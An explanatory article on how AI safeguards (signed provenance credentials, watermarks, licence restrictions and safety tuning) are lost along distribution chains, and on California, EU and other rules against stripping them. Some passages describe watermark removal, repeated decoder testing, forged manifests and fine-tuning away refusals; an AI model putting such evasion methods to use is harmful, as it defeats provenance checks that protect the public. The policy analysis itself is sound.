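# Duties not to strip safeguards when redistributing AI models and outputs

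## How AI safeguards are passed on and lost

A duty not to strip safeguards requires someone who passes along an AI model, or a picture, recording or text made by one, to leave in place the protections that others attached earlier. It can fall on a hobbyist who retrains a free image model, the website that hosts the result, a company that builds an app around it, or the social network where the pictures end up. California and China have each written some of these duties into law. Others exist only in licences and contracts, and people disagree about how far any of them should reach.

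There are three kinds of AI safeguards. *Provenance data* is information about where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. *Use restrictions* are licence or contract terms that forbid certain uses of a model, such as harassment or fraud. *Safety tuning* is training that makes a model refuse, or handle with care, requests that its developer judges harmful. These safeguards get lost in different ways, mainly because they are kept in different places. Provenance data is in or beside the content file, use restrictions are in a legal text, and safety tuning is in the model itself.

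### From the developer to the viewer

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company trains an image model and publishes its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine what the model does. Anyone can now download, run and alter the model, which makes it *open-weight*. Everyone who later handles the model or its pictures is *downstream* of the company, and the company is *upstream* of them. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps these roles for the non-profit Partnership on AI, following a workshop with GitHub, the code-hosting company.

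The developer adds all three safeguards. It trains the model not to produce sexual images of real people, publishes the weights with code that signs and watermarks each picture, and includes a licence that lists forbidden uses.

A fine-tuner downloads the model and trains it further on a few thousand botanical drawings. This changes the model's weights, which makes it better at orchids but may also weaken its safety tuning. She doesn't check whether it has. She uploads the new version with a page about orchids and leaves the licence field empty.

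The hosting site, a website like Hugging Face that offers models for download, stores her files and serves them unchanged. It adds a search box and its own rules about what people may upload. It could ask her for the missing licence, but in this story it doesn't. Some hosting sites also run models for their visitors, which lets them monitor use much as an app builder can, as Srikumar and colleagues point out.

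Next a small firm finds the orchid model and puts it in a phone app. The developer's signing and watermarking code is not part of the weights, so the firm has to download it separately. Suppose the firm does, and also adds a filter on prompts and a button for reporting bad pictures. Its customers agree to the app's terms of service and never see the developer's licence.

A user generates a picture of an orchid with an AI model, crops it and saves a smaller copy. The social platform she posts it on resizes and compresses it again so that it loads quickly on phones. A stranger who scrolls past the picture sees nothing to show that a model made it.

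In this chain, the developer passes the model to the app builder, and the app passes the picture to the stranger. Use restrictions and safety tuning belong to the model. Provenance data belongs to the picture, but the code that produces it has to travel with the model, so provenance can be lost when a model stops marking its pictures or when a marked picture loses its mark. WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that helps people capture and preserve video evidence, made this distinction in a letter to a California state senator. It said most of the practical loss happens downstream of the developer, where a licensee strips the marks out of the system or an intermediary reprocesses the content with no duty to preserve them.

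Real chains are more complicated than the orchid example. Fine-tuning may happen five times or not at all, and one company may occupy several roles. With a closed model, which outsiders reach only through the developer's own servers, the developer does much of the work itself and keeps more direct means of stopping misuse. With an open-weight model, those means are spread across several parties. Srikumar and colleagues illustrate this with sexual images made of people without their consent. The developer can screen the training data, and the developer or a fine-tuner can add filters. A hosting site can moderate models tailored to making such images, an app builder can add detection and reporting, and a social platform can limit the images' spread. They also cite studies suggesting that responsibilities tend to go unmet in a chain this complicated.

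### How Content Credentials work

Photographs have carried metadata such as the camera model, date and caption for decades, but anyone with the right software can rewrite it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body with more than 300 member organisations, institutions and individuals, publishes a format for signed records that make such rewriting detectable. These records are called Content Credentials, or *manifests*.

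A manifest has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The *assertions* are statements about the file. Two are compulsory: a list of actions (created, opened, cropped) and a *hard binding*, which ties the manifest to that file alone. The *claim* gathers the assertions together. The *signature* seals the claim, using the same kind of certificate that browsers use to check a website's identity.

The hard binding relies on a hash function, which turns any string of bytes into a short number. C2PA's guidance for implementers recommends SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. The app computes a hash of the picture file's bytes, stores it in the manifest and adds a signature that covers it. Later, a checking tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If they match and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the covered bytes since the signing. A forger who alters the picture changes its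 hash, and replacing the stored hash to match makes the signature fail.

Now the user crops her orchid picture. The new file *f*′ has different bytes from *f*, so H(*f*′) will not equal *h*, and the binding breaks. Trimming some background breaks it just as pasting in another person's face would. Saving the picture in another format also breaks it, even if a viewer could see no change. C2PA's explainer compares the file and its manifest to two puzzle pieces that stop fitting after any alteration, however slight.

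C2PA's technical specification lets the hash cover some or all of a file's bytes, so the usual shorthand, "exact bytes", is slightly imprecise. A manifest stored inside the file must be left out because it cannot contain a hash of itself, and a signer may also exclude ordinary metadata such as a caption. Editing an excluded caption might therefore leave the binding intact, but cropping the picture will break it because the hash covers the picture data. The specification states explicitly that the binding should match only the one file and none of the versions derived from it.

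Cropping a photograph can add a new entry to its provenance record. C2PA gives the example of a newspaper whose picture desk opens a photograph from a credentialed camera, crops it and darkens the corners. The editing software writes a second manifest with a new hash of the cropped file. That manifest lists the edits and records the original as the *parent* of the new version. The first manifest stays in the file, so a reader can follow the history back to the camera.

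The link is weaker than the original binding because the uncropped picture is no longer there to check against the camera's hash, although the camera's signature can still be verified. The reader has to trust that the newspaper's software checked the original when it was opened, and that the newspaper made only the listed edits. A chain of credentials is therefore only as reliable as its least trustworthy signer.

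Software can do this relinking automatically. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes a content delivery network, a service that stores and serves images for other websites, which updates the credentials whenever it resizes a picture. Most of the loss comes from systems that don't do this. When WITNESS reviewed manifests in circulation on major platforms, it found that a broken link with no replacement was among the most common ways provenance was lost. In its comments on California's SB 1000, WITNESS asked the state to require an updated, linked disclosure when an AI system crops or converts marked content. The bill became law in September 2026.

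An intact credential shows who signed the file and that the covered bytes have not changed since, but not that the signer told the truth. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) advises against relying on the C2PA format for now in high-stakes uses such as journalism and legal evidence.

### How watermarks work

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, an encoder makes changes too slight for people to notice, and a decoder reads the hidden signal, ideally even after someone has resized or compressed the file. The signal can usually hold little more than an identifying number.

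If the app stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository, a checking tool can read that number from a stripped picture, look it up and retrieve the manifest. C2PA gives the example of a broadcaster whose production line includes old equipment that destroys credentials. The broadcaster watermarks each video before it enters the old equipment, reads the watermark afterward, retrieves the lost manifest and attaches it to a new one, which records the gap. If needed, the tool can search by fingerprint instead, using a number computed from the picture's general appearance, but this may find a merely similar picture, so a person needs to check the match.

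Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to lose. A good watermark is more likely to survive, though it provides less certain evidence. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a 2026 Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, recommends using the two together and treating a metadata manifest recovered through a watermark as strong evidence only under defined conditions. The study cites research in which attackers removed watermarks almost completely with little harm to the picture. No robust watermarking method exists for plain black-and-white images. If anyone can use the decoder, an attacker can also keep adjusting a picture and testing it until the decoder no longer detects the watermark.

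Attackers can also add a false mark to a genuine photograph to make it look synthetic, which may help someone who is embarrassed by the photograph. As a partial defence against copied watermarks, C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the original in its manifest and comparing it with the picture that now bears the mark.

With open-weight models, users can avoid some watermarks without having to remove them. If separate code adds the watermark after the model has run, anyone who runs the model with other code can leave it out. Srikumar and colleagues made this point about text generators in 2024, and it also applies to image models built the same way.

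### Licences and the terms nobody copies

Use restrictions are passed on as text, usually in a licence file, an entry in a form on the hosting site, or the model's description page. The model runs just as well if someone deletes all of this text.

Open-weight models come with roughly three kinds of licence. A *permissive* licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets recipients do nearly anything with the work, including releasing their own version under different terms, if they keep certain notices. A *copyleft* licence, such as the GPL, also allows any use, but anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same licence. A *use-restricted* licence, such as the OpenRAIL family or Meta's Llama Community License, forbids listed purposes and may include a flow-down clause that requires each recipient to impose the same terms on the next.

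Flow-down clauses pass on prohibitions through a mechanism similar to the one copyleft uses to pass on freedoms. Open-source norms reject limits on what people may use software for, so supporters of the two approaches have long disagreed. Srikumar and colleagues warn that restrictive licences could drive users towards less restricted models and so reduce investment in the safest ones. They add that in most cases only the rightsholder, or an agent acting for it, can enforce a licence, so a third party harmed by an altered model usually cannot.

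The orchid fine-tuner broke the chain of terms by failing to restate them, though she deleted nothing. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, describe this as a mismatch built into open-weight reuse. A model's abilities pass to its descendants through the weights, while its restrictions survive only if each new publisher restates them. In their audit of Hugging Face, visible evidence of such restrictions halved with every 1.31 steps of reuse. They note that this concerns only what an outsider can find. A restriction may remain legally binding after it has vanished from every public page, so even a conscientious recipient may be bound by terms she has no practical way to discover.

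### Safety tuning and changed weights

Safety tuning is part of a model's weights, so every exact copy includes it without anyone having to restate it or even know about it. It is the most durable of the three safeguards when a model is copied unchanged.

Safety tuning is passed on in a model's weights, so it can be lost when further training changes them. Nothing marks off the weights responsible for careful behaviour from the rest. Srikumar and colleagues note that fine-tuning can leave a model safer or less safe, depending on the fine-tuner's intent and method. Some people remove the safety tuning on purpose and publish the result as a model that no longer refuses requests.

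The damage is also hard to see. Anyone who looks for a licence can see that it is missing, and any checking tool can detect a broken hash. A developer could sign its weights too, and a failed check would then show that someone had changed them, but only testing would show whether the model still refuses what it used to refuse. Filters in an app are separate from the weights. They screen the model's inputs or outputs, and they are lost when someone takes the weights without the app.

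The same act can thus be harmless to one safeguard and fatal to another.

| What someone does | Provenance data | Use restrictions | Safety tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model's files unchanged | New pictures carry it if the marking code comes too | Stay visible if the licence file comes too | Survives |
| Fine-tunes the model and republishes it | Depends again on the marking code | Disappear from view unless restated | May weaken or vanish |
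| Crops or re-encodes a picture | The hard binding breaks; a watermark may survive | No effect | No effect |

### Removal, careless loss and failure to pass on

Safeguards go missing through three kinds of conduct, and a rule that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

*Deliberate removal* is the most obvious way safeguards are lost. In a scenario from C2PA's guidance, a man called Mallory takes an old video of civil unrest, replaces its manifest with one of his own and circulates the video as recent. A licensee also removes a safeguard deliberately by changing an image system so that it stops marking pictures, as does anyone who trains a model to stop refusing requests.

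*Careless loss* is a side effect of doing something else. The social platform compressed the orchid image to save bandwidth, and the fine-tuner weakened the safety tuning while teaching the model botany. *Failure to pass on* is an omission. Someone needed to act at the hand-off to keep the safeguard in place, and nobody did, so the licence field stayed empty or the firm never fetched the signing code. Cropping an image can involve both. It unavoidably breaks the credential's binding to the image, and any fault lies in not issuing a new credential afterwards.

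A ban on stripping safeguards covers Mallory, but it doesn't obviously cover the platform. Nor does it cover the empty licence field, which calls for a positive duty to act. Srikumar and colleagues draw a related distinction between misuse, which is intentional, and reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed action. They suggest product-safety rules for recklessness and broader public-safety measures for misuse.

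However, intent is hard to infer from the result, because a picture without a manifest looks the same whether someone removed the manifest deliberately or lost it by accident. The categories also blur over time. A platform that accidentally strips credentials in its first month is careless, but "careless" may be too mild a description if it has known about the fault for two years and not fixed it.

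Deliberately removing provenance data is not always wrong. A photographer may need to hide her location or identity. C2PA's specification lets software redact a particular assertion, provided it records the deletion, but does not allow redaction of the list of actions or the hard binding. C2PA's guidance advises against removing a whole set of manifests, but accepts that a publisher may sometimes want to drop all details of how a picture was taken and edited and leave only its own. A duty to preserve all provenance data would prohibit these removals as well as malicious ones.

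### What small losses add up to

Suppose each of four hand-offs preserves a safeguard 90% of the time, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The share of copies that still carry the safeguard at the end is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

or about 66%. A third of the copies have lost it, though everyone along the way did fairly well. For 90% of copies to come through all four, each hand-off would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

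The worst hand-off limits the share of copies that keep their safeguards. If three hand-offs each preserve safeguards in 90% of copies and a fourth in only 10%, about 7% of copies still have them at the end, and improving the other three could not raise that above 10%. If all four preserve 90%, about 66% of copies keep their safeguards when the losses are independent. The share is higher when one cause, such as an awkward file format, affects the same copies at every stage.

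The 90% figure is only an illustration, and it looks too high for use restrictions. Xu and colleagues fitted a half-life of 1.31 steps to their data, which means that visible restrictions survive each step about 59% of the time and survive four steps roughly 12% of the time.

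## What California requires of developers, licensees, hosting sites and platforms

The California AI Transparency Act divides responsibility for provenance data among the people who handle a model and its output. A developer must mark its system's output. A licensee must act when the developer notifies it that its copy no longer complies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip the marks, and hosting sites may not knowingly offer models that do not add them. The marking duties cover images, video and audio but not text. The Act does not protect use restrictions or safety tuning, so the fine-tuner did not violate it by weakening her orchid model's refusals.

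### Four bills in two years

*Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) created the California AI Transparency Act, which applied to developers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users, and to their licensees. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved that date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms, hosting sites and camera makers that take effect later.

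On 30 September 2026 the Governor signed two more bills. SB 1000 (chapter 861) rewrote the duties of developers and licensees. The legislature had passed it as an urgency measure, so it took effect at once, when the original rules for developers had been in force for 59 days. AB 2713 (chapter 856) rewrote the platform duties, which still begin on 1 January 2027.

Commentaries from earlier in 2026 often describe drafts of SB 1000 that never became law. According to a California Legislature analysis, one draft gave a developer 48 hours to revoke the licence of a customer that had disabled the marking. A later draft allowed 72 hours, but termination was still the only permitted response. The enacted text gives the developer a choice of response; the non-profit newsroom CalMatters (2026) reproduces it along with the drafts.

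### What a developer must mark

The Act calls a developer a *covered provider*, meaning anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public can access in California. A covered provider must put a *latent disclosure*, a machine-readable mark, in any image, video or audio that its system creates or alters. The mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or altered it. It can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that lists it.

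A watermark has little room for data, but a developer can use one to hold the link. The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and comply or interoperate with widely recognised industry standards. The Act does not name a technology. Signed metadata alone would probably fail the permanence test, and a private watermark that only its maker can read might fail the standards test, so a cautious developer would use both signed metadata and a watermark.

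All of this applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and SB 1000 widened what that phrase covers. Under SB 942, a developer had to include some mark in every case, and feasibility limited only how much information the mark carried and how permanent it had to be. Feasibility now limits the whole duty, so a developer could argue that no workable mark exists for some kinds of output, perhaps plain black-and-white images. But SB 1000 also dropped SB 942's excuse for leaving out information that was feasible but not "reasonable" to include.

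The Act's definition of a generative AI system includes systems that write text, so the maker of a text-only chatbot is formally a covered provider, but the disclosure duty does not require it to mark its output. In its April analysis of AB 2713, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) observed that it is far less clear how to watermark text than images and video.

SB 1000 also excuses *minor modifications*. These are changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, file resizing, scaling, cropping, file format conversion, and the removal of noise from audio. An AI editor that only sharpens a photo therefore doesn't have to mark it as altered by AI. The list covers these techniques whatever their effect, so cropping a bystander out of a news photograph counts as minor even if it changes what the picture appears to show.

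The exception frees a developer from adding a mark but does not permit anyone to remove an existing one. But under the exception, if an AI editing tool breaks a picture's Content Credentials by cropping it, the tool's developer need not issue the updated, linked disclosure that WITNESS had requested.

SB 942 also required developers to offer users a visible label, which it called a "manifest disclosure" (unrelated to C2PA's manifests), but SB 1000 deleted that duty. Senator Becker, who wrote both bills, justified the deletion by arguing that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. His statement appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of SB 1000, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

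A developer must provide a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made or altered a file. The developer may send users to a suitable third-party tool, which makes the duty easier for small developers to meet. It may also reasonably limit access to prevent malicious use, such as repeated testing by someone trying to defeat the watermark.

### The end of the million-user threshold

SB 1000 deleted the threshold, which extended these duties to any developer whose system the public can access in California. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary from the day after the signing, says businesses previously outside the Act may now have to comply. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary from August, before the bill became law, urged people who publish or host model weights to read it.

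The Act does not specify how much someone must change a model before it becomes a new one. It is therefore unclear whether the orchid fine-tuner, who trained someone else's model further and published the result, has "produced" a generative AI system. If she has, she must ensure its pictures carry marks, give the public a way to check them, and give notice to anyone who licenses the model from her. If she hasn't, she is only a licensee. The firm that built the phone app faces the same uncertainty because it wrote code around a model it did not train.

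The answer affects how far the Act reaches along the distribution chain. Its rules for licensees cover only one hand-off, from a covered provider to the party it licenses. With the threshold gone, however, a fine-tuner or app builder who counts as a covered provider has the full set of duties, regardless of the terms of their contract with the original developer. On that reading, the marking duty would apply again to each new version of the model. It would also apply to hobbyists, since the Act does not scale the duties to the developer's size.

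There are two exemptions. The first covers products that provide only video games without user-generated content; SB 942 had also exempted television, streaming and films. The second, which lasts until 1 January 2029, covers systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities.

### When a licensee's system stops marking

SB 942 required developers to include a flow-down clause in their licence contracts, obliging licensees to keep the system capable of marking its output. A developer had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee had removed this capability. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

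SB 1000 removed the compulsory contract term. When granting a licence, a developer now only has to notify the licensee of its obligations under the Act. If the developer later knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer must either terminate the licensee's authorisation or send a notice of the violation within 72 hours of the discovery. The notice must also explain that the developer has to report continued non-compliance to the Attorney General.

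A licensee that receives this notice must either bring the system back into compliance or stop using it and stop making it available, including any copies and modified versions. It has 96 hours from receiving the notice to tell the developer which it did. On a strict reading, this deadline applies only to the report, but Morrison Foerster takes it to cover the repair or shutdown as well. The difference is small in practice, because a licensee can't truthfully report an action it hasn't taken.

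Suppose the developer of the original image model learns at 9 am on Monday 7 December 2026 that the app firm has disabled the marking code. The developer takes the full 72 hours it is allowed, then sends a notice that arrives immediately. The table compares the two rules as if SB 942's version were still in force.

| Date and time | Original rule (SB 942) | Enacted rule (SB 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 December, 9 am | Developer discovers the change; 96 hours begin | Developer discovers the change; 72 hours begin |
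| Thursday 10 December, 9 am | Developer may still be preparing to revoke | Deadline to terminate or give notice; the licensee's 96 hours begin on receipt |
| Friday 11 December, 9 am | Deadline to revoke; the licensee must stop after revocation | Licensee has three days left |
| Monday 14 December, 9 am | No further step | Deadline for the licensee to report that it has complied or stopped |
| Afterwards | Public lawyers can seek an injunction if the licensee carries on | Developer reports the licensee to the Attorney General if no report came, or if the licensee reported doing neither |

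The new procedure starts sooner than the old one but can end later. A system that doesn't mark its output could stay available for a week after the developer found out, compared with four days under the old rule if the licensee stopped when its license was revoked. But the new procedure lets a firm that disabled the marking by mistake repair it and keep its product. The developer's report to the Attorney General has no deadline.

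If the developer chooses termination, the procedure is much shorter. A terminated licensee that keeps running the system seems to owe less under this part of the Act than one that received a notice, unless it is also a covered provider. The duty to repair or stop applies to a licensee that "receives a notice". SB 942 expressly required a licensee to stop after revocation, but SB 1000 has no equivalent for a licensee whose authorisation ends. The developer could still sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement if it had grounds.

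The procedure also depends on what the developer knows. SB 1000 states that developers need not monitor, investigate or inquire into what licensees do with a system. This protects small developers from a task they could hardly perform, but it also gives every developer a reason not to look. The duty is narrower still because the licensee must be "identifiable". A company that sells access under a signed contract knows its customers, but one that publishes weights for anonymous download may learn that someone known only by a username has disabled the marking and have nobody to send a notice to.

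It can also be unclear whether a system has been "modified". The app firm in the orchid example could have disabled the marking code, or never downloaded it, since the code was not part of the weights. Disabling the code is plainly a modification. If the firm never downloaded it, the firm could argue that it ran the weights exactly as they came. The counterargument is that the licensed "system" consisted of the weights and marking code together, so leaving out the code changed the system. The Act doesn't settle the point, but a developer could strengthen its position by defining the system that way in its licence.

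### What platforms owe from January 2027

The platform duties apply to social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding 12 months. A messaging service counts as mass messaging if its users can send content to more than 100 people at once. The duties do not apply to smaller forums or internet access providers.

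GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the enacted duties. A platform must detect whether provenance data comes with the content it distributes. It must show users whether that data identifies the content as generated or substantially altered by AI, or as captured by a camera or recorder, and let them inspect the details. It also "shall not, to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" *system provenance data* or digital signatures.

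System provenance data means provenance data that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user, such as the type of device or AI system that made the file. A platform may therefore delete a photographer's name or location if it keeps the rest. This protects her privacy better than a duty to preserve everything would, though removing personal details from a signed record without breaking the signature takes some care.

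AB 2713 extended the ban on stripping provenance data to files that users download from a platform. AB 853 had mentioned only content that people uploaded or that the platform distributed, so a platform could arguably show a credential on screen and omit it from the saved copy. The change arose from a dispute over piracy. Under AB 853, a platform could meet the inspection duty by letting users download content with its provenance data attached, and copyright owners feared that this would encourage copying, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026). Platforms that choose the download option may now offer the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content.

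The platforms' duties cover only data in a format that complies or interoperates with widely adopted specifications. Becker cited this limit as a reason for SB 1000, arguing that SB 942 did not hold developers to the same standards, so they could mark content in ways that platforms had no obligation to read. The gap was narrower than he suggested, because SB 942 did require marks "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", but SB 1000's wording now matches the platform rule more closely.

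An earlier version of AB 853 flatly prohibited platforms from stripping system provenance data, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's successive versions (*AB 853*, 2025). Legislators later added "knowingly" and "to the extent technically feasible" to the ban. They also dropped advertising networks and web browsers from the definition of a platform, and removed a ban on tools designed mainly to strip latent disclosures.

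The Act has no rule against stripping a mark that applies to someone who is neither a platform nor a developer. It therefore does not cover Mallory, who replaced the manifest on an old video in C2PA's scenario, and it does not prohibit the software he used.

### A resizing pipeline

Suppose the orchid picture arrives at a large platform in January 2027 with a C2PA manifest and a watermark. The platform makes three smaller copies for different screens, and its image software discards all metadata whenever it writes a new file.

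The Act doesn't define "knowingly", so it is unclear whether a platform that strips manifests automatically does so knowingly. Its engineers know what the software does to every file, but nobody at the company may know about a particular file. If general knowledge of the process is enough, the platform is in violation from the first day. If the state has to prove that someone knew about the particular file, the ban would almost never apply to automated systems, which handle nearly everything on a large platform.

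The detection duty makes the narrow reading less useful to platforms, because a platform that complies with it will have checked the picture and recorded that a manifest was present. A platform could try to run the check after resizing, when the manifest is already gone. The wording slightly supports this approach, since the detection duty refers to content "distributed on" the platform, whereas the stripping ban also covers content "uploaded to" it. Still, a company that chose this order to avoid finding manifests would have a weak claim to ignorance, as would one that received complaints about the fault and did not fix it.

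Whether keeping the data is technically feasible depends on what the platform has to keep. Resizing an image always breaks the original hard binding, but the platform can issue a new, linked manifest. At least one content delivery network already does this automatically, so a large platform would find it difficult to argue that this is impossible for ordinary image formats. Cost would be an even weaker argument, because the platform rule includes only the words "technically feasible", while part of SB 942 uses "technically feasible and reasonable".

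But the ban may not require a new manifest. A platform could copy the old manifest into the smaller file, even though resizing has broken its binding to the image, without stripping anything in the ordinary sense. A checking tool would then report a mismatch, which could mislead viewers into suspecting a harmless picture. The state would have some grounds to object under the separate duty to show provenance information *reliably*. However, the Act doesn't say that a platform must re-sign what it resizes, so it addresses the most likely cause of broken credentials only indirectly.

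Screenshots and compression software can remove watermarks fairly easily, according to the committee's April analysis, and Becker's statement concedes that some marking methods don't survive compression or file conversion. If heavy compression destroys the orchid's watermark, the platform could argue that keeping it was not feasible at the file sizes its users need. The developer could argue that a watermark able to survive such compression was not feasible either. If both are right, the watermark would be lost without anyone having violated the Act. A platform that could preserve the watermark by compressing slightly less would have a weaker case.

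### Hosting sites and a marking switch

The rule for hosting sites also begins on 1 January 2027. A site may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not place the disclosures the Act requires of developers. AB 853 introduced this rule, and neither of the September 2026 bills amended it. It applies to sites of any size that offer source code or model weights for download. A site that only runs models for its visitors is not a hosting site under the Act, though it may be a covered provider.

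SB 1000 probably widened the rule, though it didn't change the rule's text. While the disclosure duty applied only to systems with more than a million users, a hosting site could argue that smaller models weren't required to place disclosures. That argument no longer works for image, video and audio models, but it should still work for text-only models. Otherwise the rule would forbid hosting sites from offering nearly all text-only models, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. The rule also makes no exception for old models. An image model published in 2022 and still available for download in January 2027 is not exempt, whereas the disclosure duty for camera makers applies only to devices first produced for sale from 2028.

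Suppose a hosting site offers an open-weight image model with code that marks every picture by default, but a user can switch the marking off by changing one line. Does this system "place disclosures"?

The developer would argue that the system complies, since it marks pictures when someone runs it as published. The Act requires the mark to be extraordinarily difficult to remove from the content, but it does not expressly require the marking function to be difficult to disable. The licensee rules support this reading, because they assume that a system can comply when the developer releases it and stop complying after somebody changes it.

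The state could answer that a mark is not permanent in any useful sense if each user decides whether to have one, and that the weights place no disclosures without the accompanying code. If that argument succeeded, a hosting site could safely offer only models whose marking is part of the weights. But the qualifier "to the extent it is technically feasible" applies here too, through the reference to the developer's duty. Unless the mark can be reliably built into the weights of a particular kind of model, the developer seems to have the better argument when marking is on by default.

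The case is clearer if a fine-tuner uploads a version with the marking code deleted and writes "no watermark" on the model's page. That system doesn't place disclosures, so the remaining issue is whether the site knows. The Act does not require sites to inspect uploads, and a site with a great many models could reasonably deny knowing about this one until somebody reported it. After a specific report, continuing to offer the model would be hard to defend. In practice, sites will probably remove models in response to complaints, although the Act sets no procedure or deadline for doing so.

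An upload containing only weights falls between these cases. The missing code might be on another page, or the user might be expected to supply it, as with the orchid model. A hosting site could reduce the uncertainty by asking uploaders of image models how their model marks its output. The Act doesn't require it to ask, and the answers would give it the kind of knowledge that creates liability.

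### Penalties

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it, but a person harmed by an unmarked fake cannot sue for it under the Act. For a covered provider, large platform or camera maker, each day in violation counts separately, so 30 days would cost $150,000. The CalMatters (2026) record of AB 2713 includes a draft that would have raised the penalty to $5,500, but the enacted bill kept it at $5,000. A developer that falsely presents its system as assistive technology faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, also counted daily, under a provision that expires at the start of 2029.

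Hosting sites are also liable. SB 942 penalised only covered providers, but AB 853 extended the penalty to "a violator of this chapter", which includes a hosting site that breaks its rule. SB 1000 kept that change. The sentence about daily violations does not mention hosting sites, so a site that offered one non-compliant model for 30 days might owe $5,000, where a platform would owe $150,000. The Act does not specify how to count violations by hosting sites, so the size of their risk is unclear. The state could try to count each model or each download as a separate violation. If it counted by model, 200 non-compliant models would bring the total to $1 million.

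Both earlier bills had a separate clause that let public lawyers seek an injunction and legal fees against a licensee that kept using a system after revocation. SB 1000 deleted that clause, and with it the express power to seek an injunction. The clause referred to "paragraph (3) of subdivision (c)" of the disclosure section, which would have been wrong after SB 1000 moved the licensee rules to subdivision (b). A licensee that ignores a notice is now liable for $5,000 as "a violator of this chapter". The penalty is not multiplied daily unless the licensee is also a covered provider. For a profitable app, paying $5,000 once may be cheaper than repairing the marking, and the firm may worry more about losing its licence.

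SB 1000 also stops any lawsuit filed under the penalty section before 30 September 2026 if the conduct would be lawful under the new rules. For example, a developer sued in August for failing to offer a visible label would no longer face that suit.

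## What the European Union, China and India require

The European Union requires suppliers of generative AI systems to mark their output, but mostly does not require people who later handle that output to keep the marks. China prohibits anyone from maliciously removing labels. India prohibits online services that offer AI generation tools from letting users remove the labels. All of these rules concern provenance data. None of the three has a general rule against removing safety tuning. The closest EU test is based on the amount of computing power used, and removing safety tuning uses very little.

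### Who must mark output in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires *providers* of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Unlike California's Act, Article 50(2) covers text.

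The duty does not apply to a system that assists with standard editing, or that doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Unlike California's fixed list of minor edits, this exception depends partly on how an edit changes the content. The provider of an AI tool that crops a bystander out of a news photograph might therefore have to argue in Europe that the exception applies.

Separate duties apply to *deployers*, who use an AI system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Under Article 50(4), they must tell the public when an image, audio recording or video is a deep fake. They must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest was written by AI, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

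Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 had amended the Act to give providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces the new clause in Italian. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the delay did not extend to the other transparency duties, such as labelling deep fakes. The grace period is now over, so an image generator launched in 2023 has the same marking duty as one launched this autumn.

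Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). National authorities supervise most systems. According to the recitals of the amending regulation (EUR-Lex), the Commission's AI Office has sole authority over most systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that made the model. The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines.

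### Models, systems and platforms

Article 50 applies to AI *systems*. A file of weights is a model, which becomes part of a system when someone adds components, such as an interface, that let people use it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that general-purpose models on their own fall outside the article, although their providers are encouraged to build marking into them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a company as the provider of a new system if it modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name. The guidelines set no minimum amount of change for this. The first provider stays responsible for the original system.

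In the orchid chain, the marking duty falls on the firm that built the phone app. The firm supplies a working system under its own name, so it must mark the pictures even if the developer's signing code went missing upstream and the firm never downloaded it. The fine-tuner published only weights, so she probably isn't the provider of a system. She might become one if she also put up a web page where visitors could generate orchid pictures, though she could argue that she wasn't supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, as the Act's definition of making a system available on the market requires. An open-source licence wouldn't help her, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems excludes those covered by Article 50.

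The EU therefore applies the duty to each new system instead of requiring each recipient to keep the safeguards it received. This works well if the marking function is lost between the developer and the app, but does little if a picture loses its mark after leaving the app.

Social platforms and hosting services that only spread other people's content are not deployers under the guidelines, and the AI Act does not make them liable. The European Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve the marking. The social platform that compresses the orchid picture and discards its manifest therefore does not violate Article 50, even if its engineers know that this happens. In California, that knowledge could make the platform liable from January 2027.

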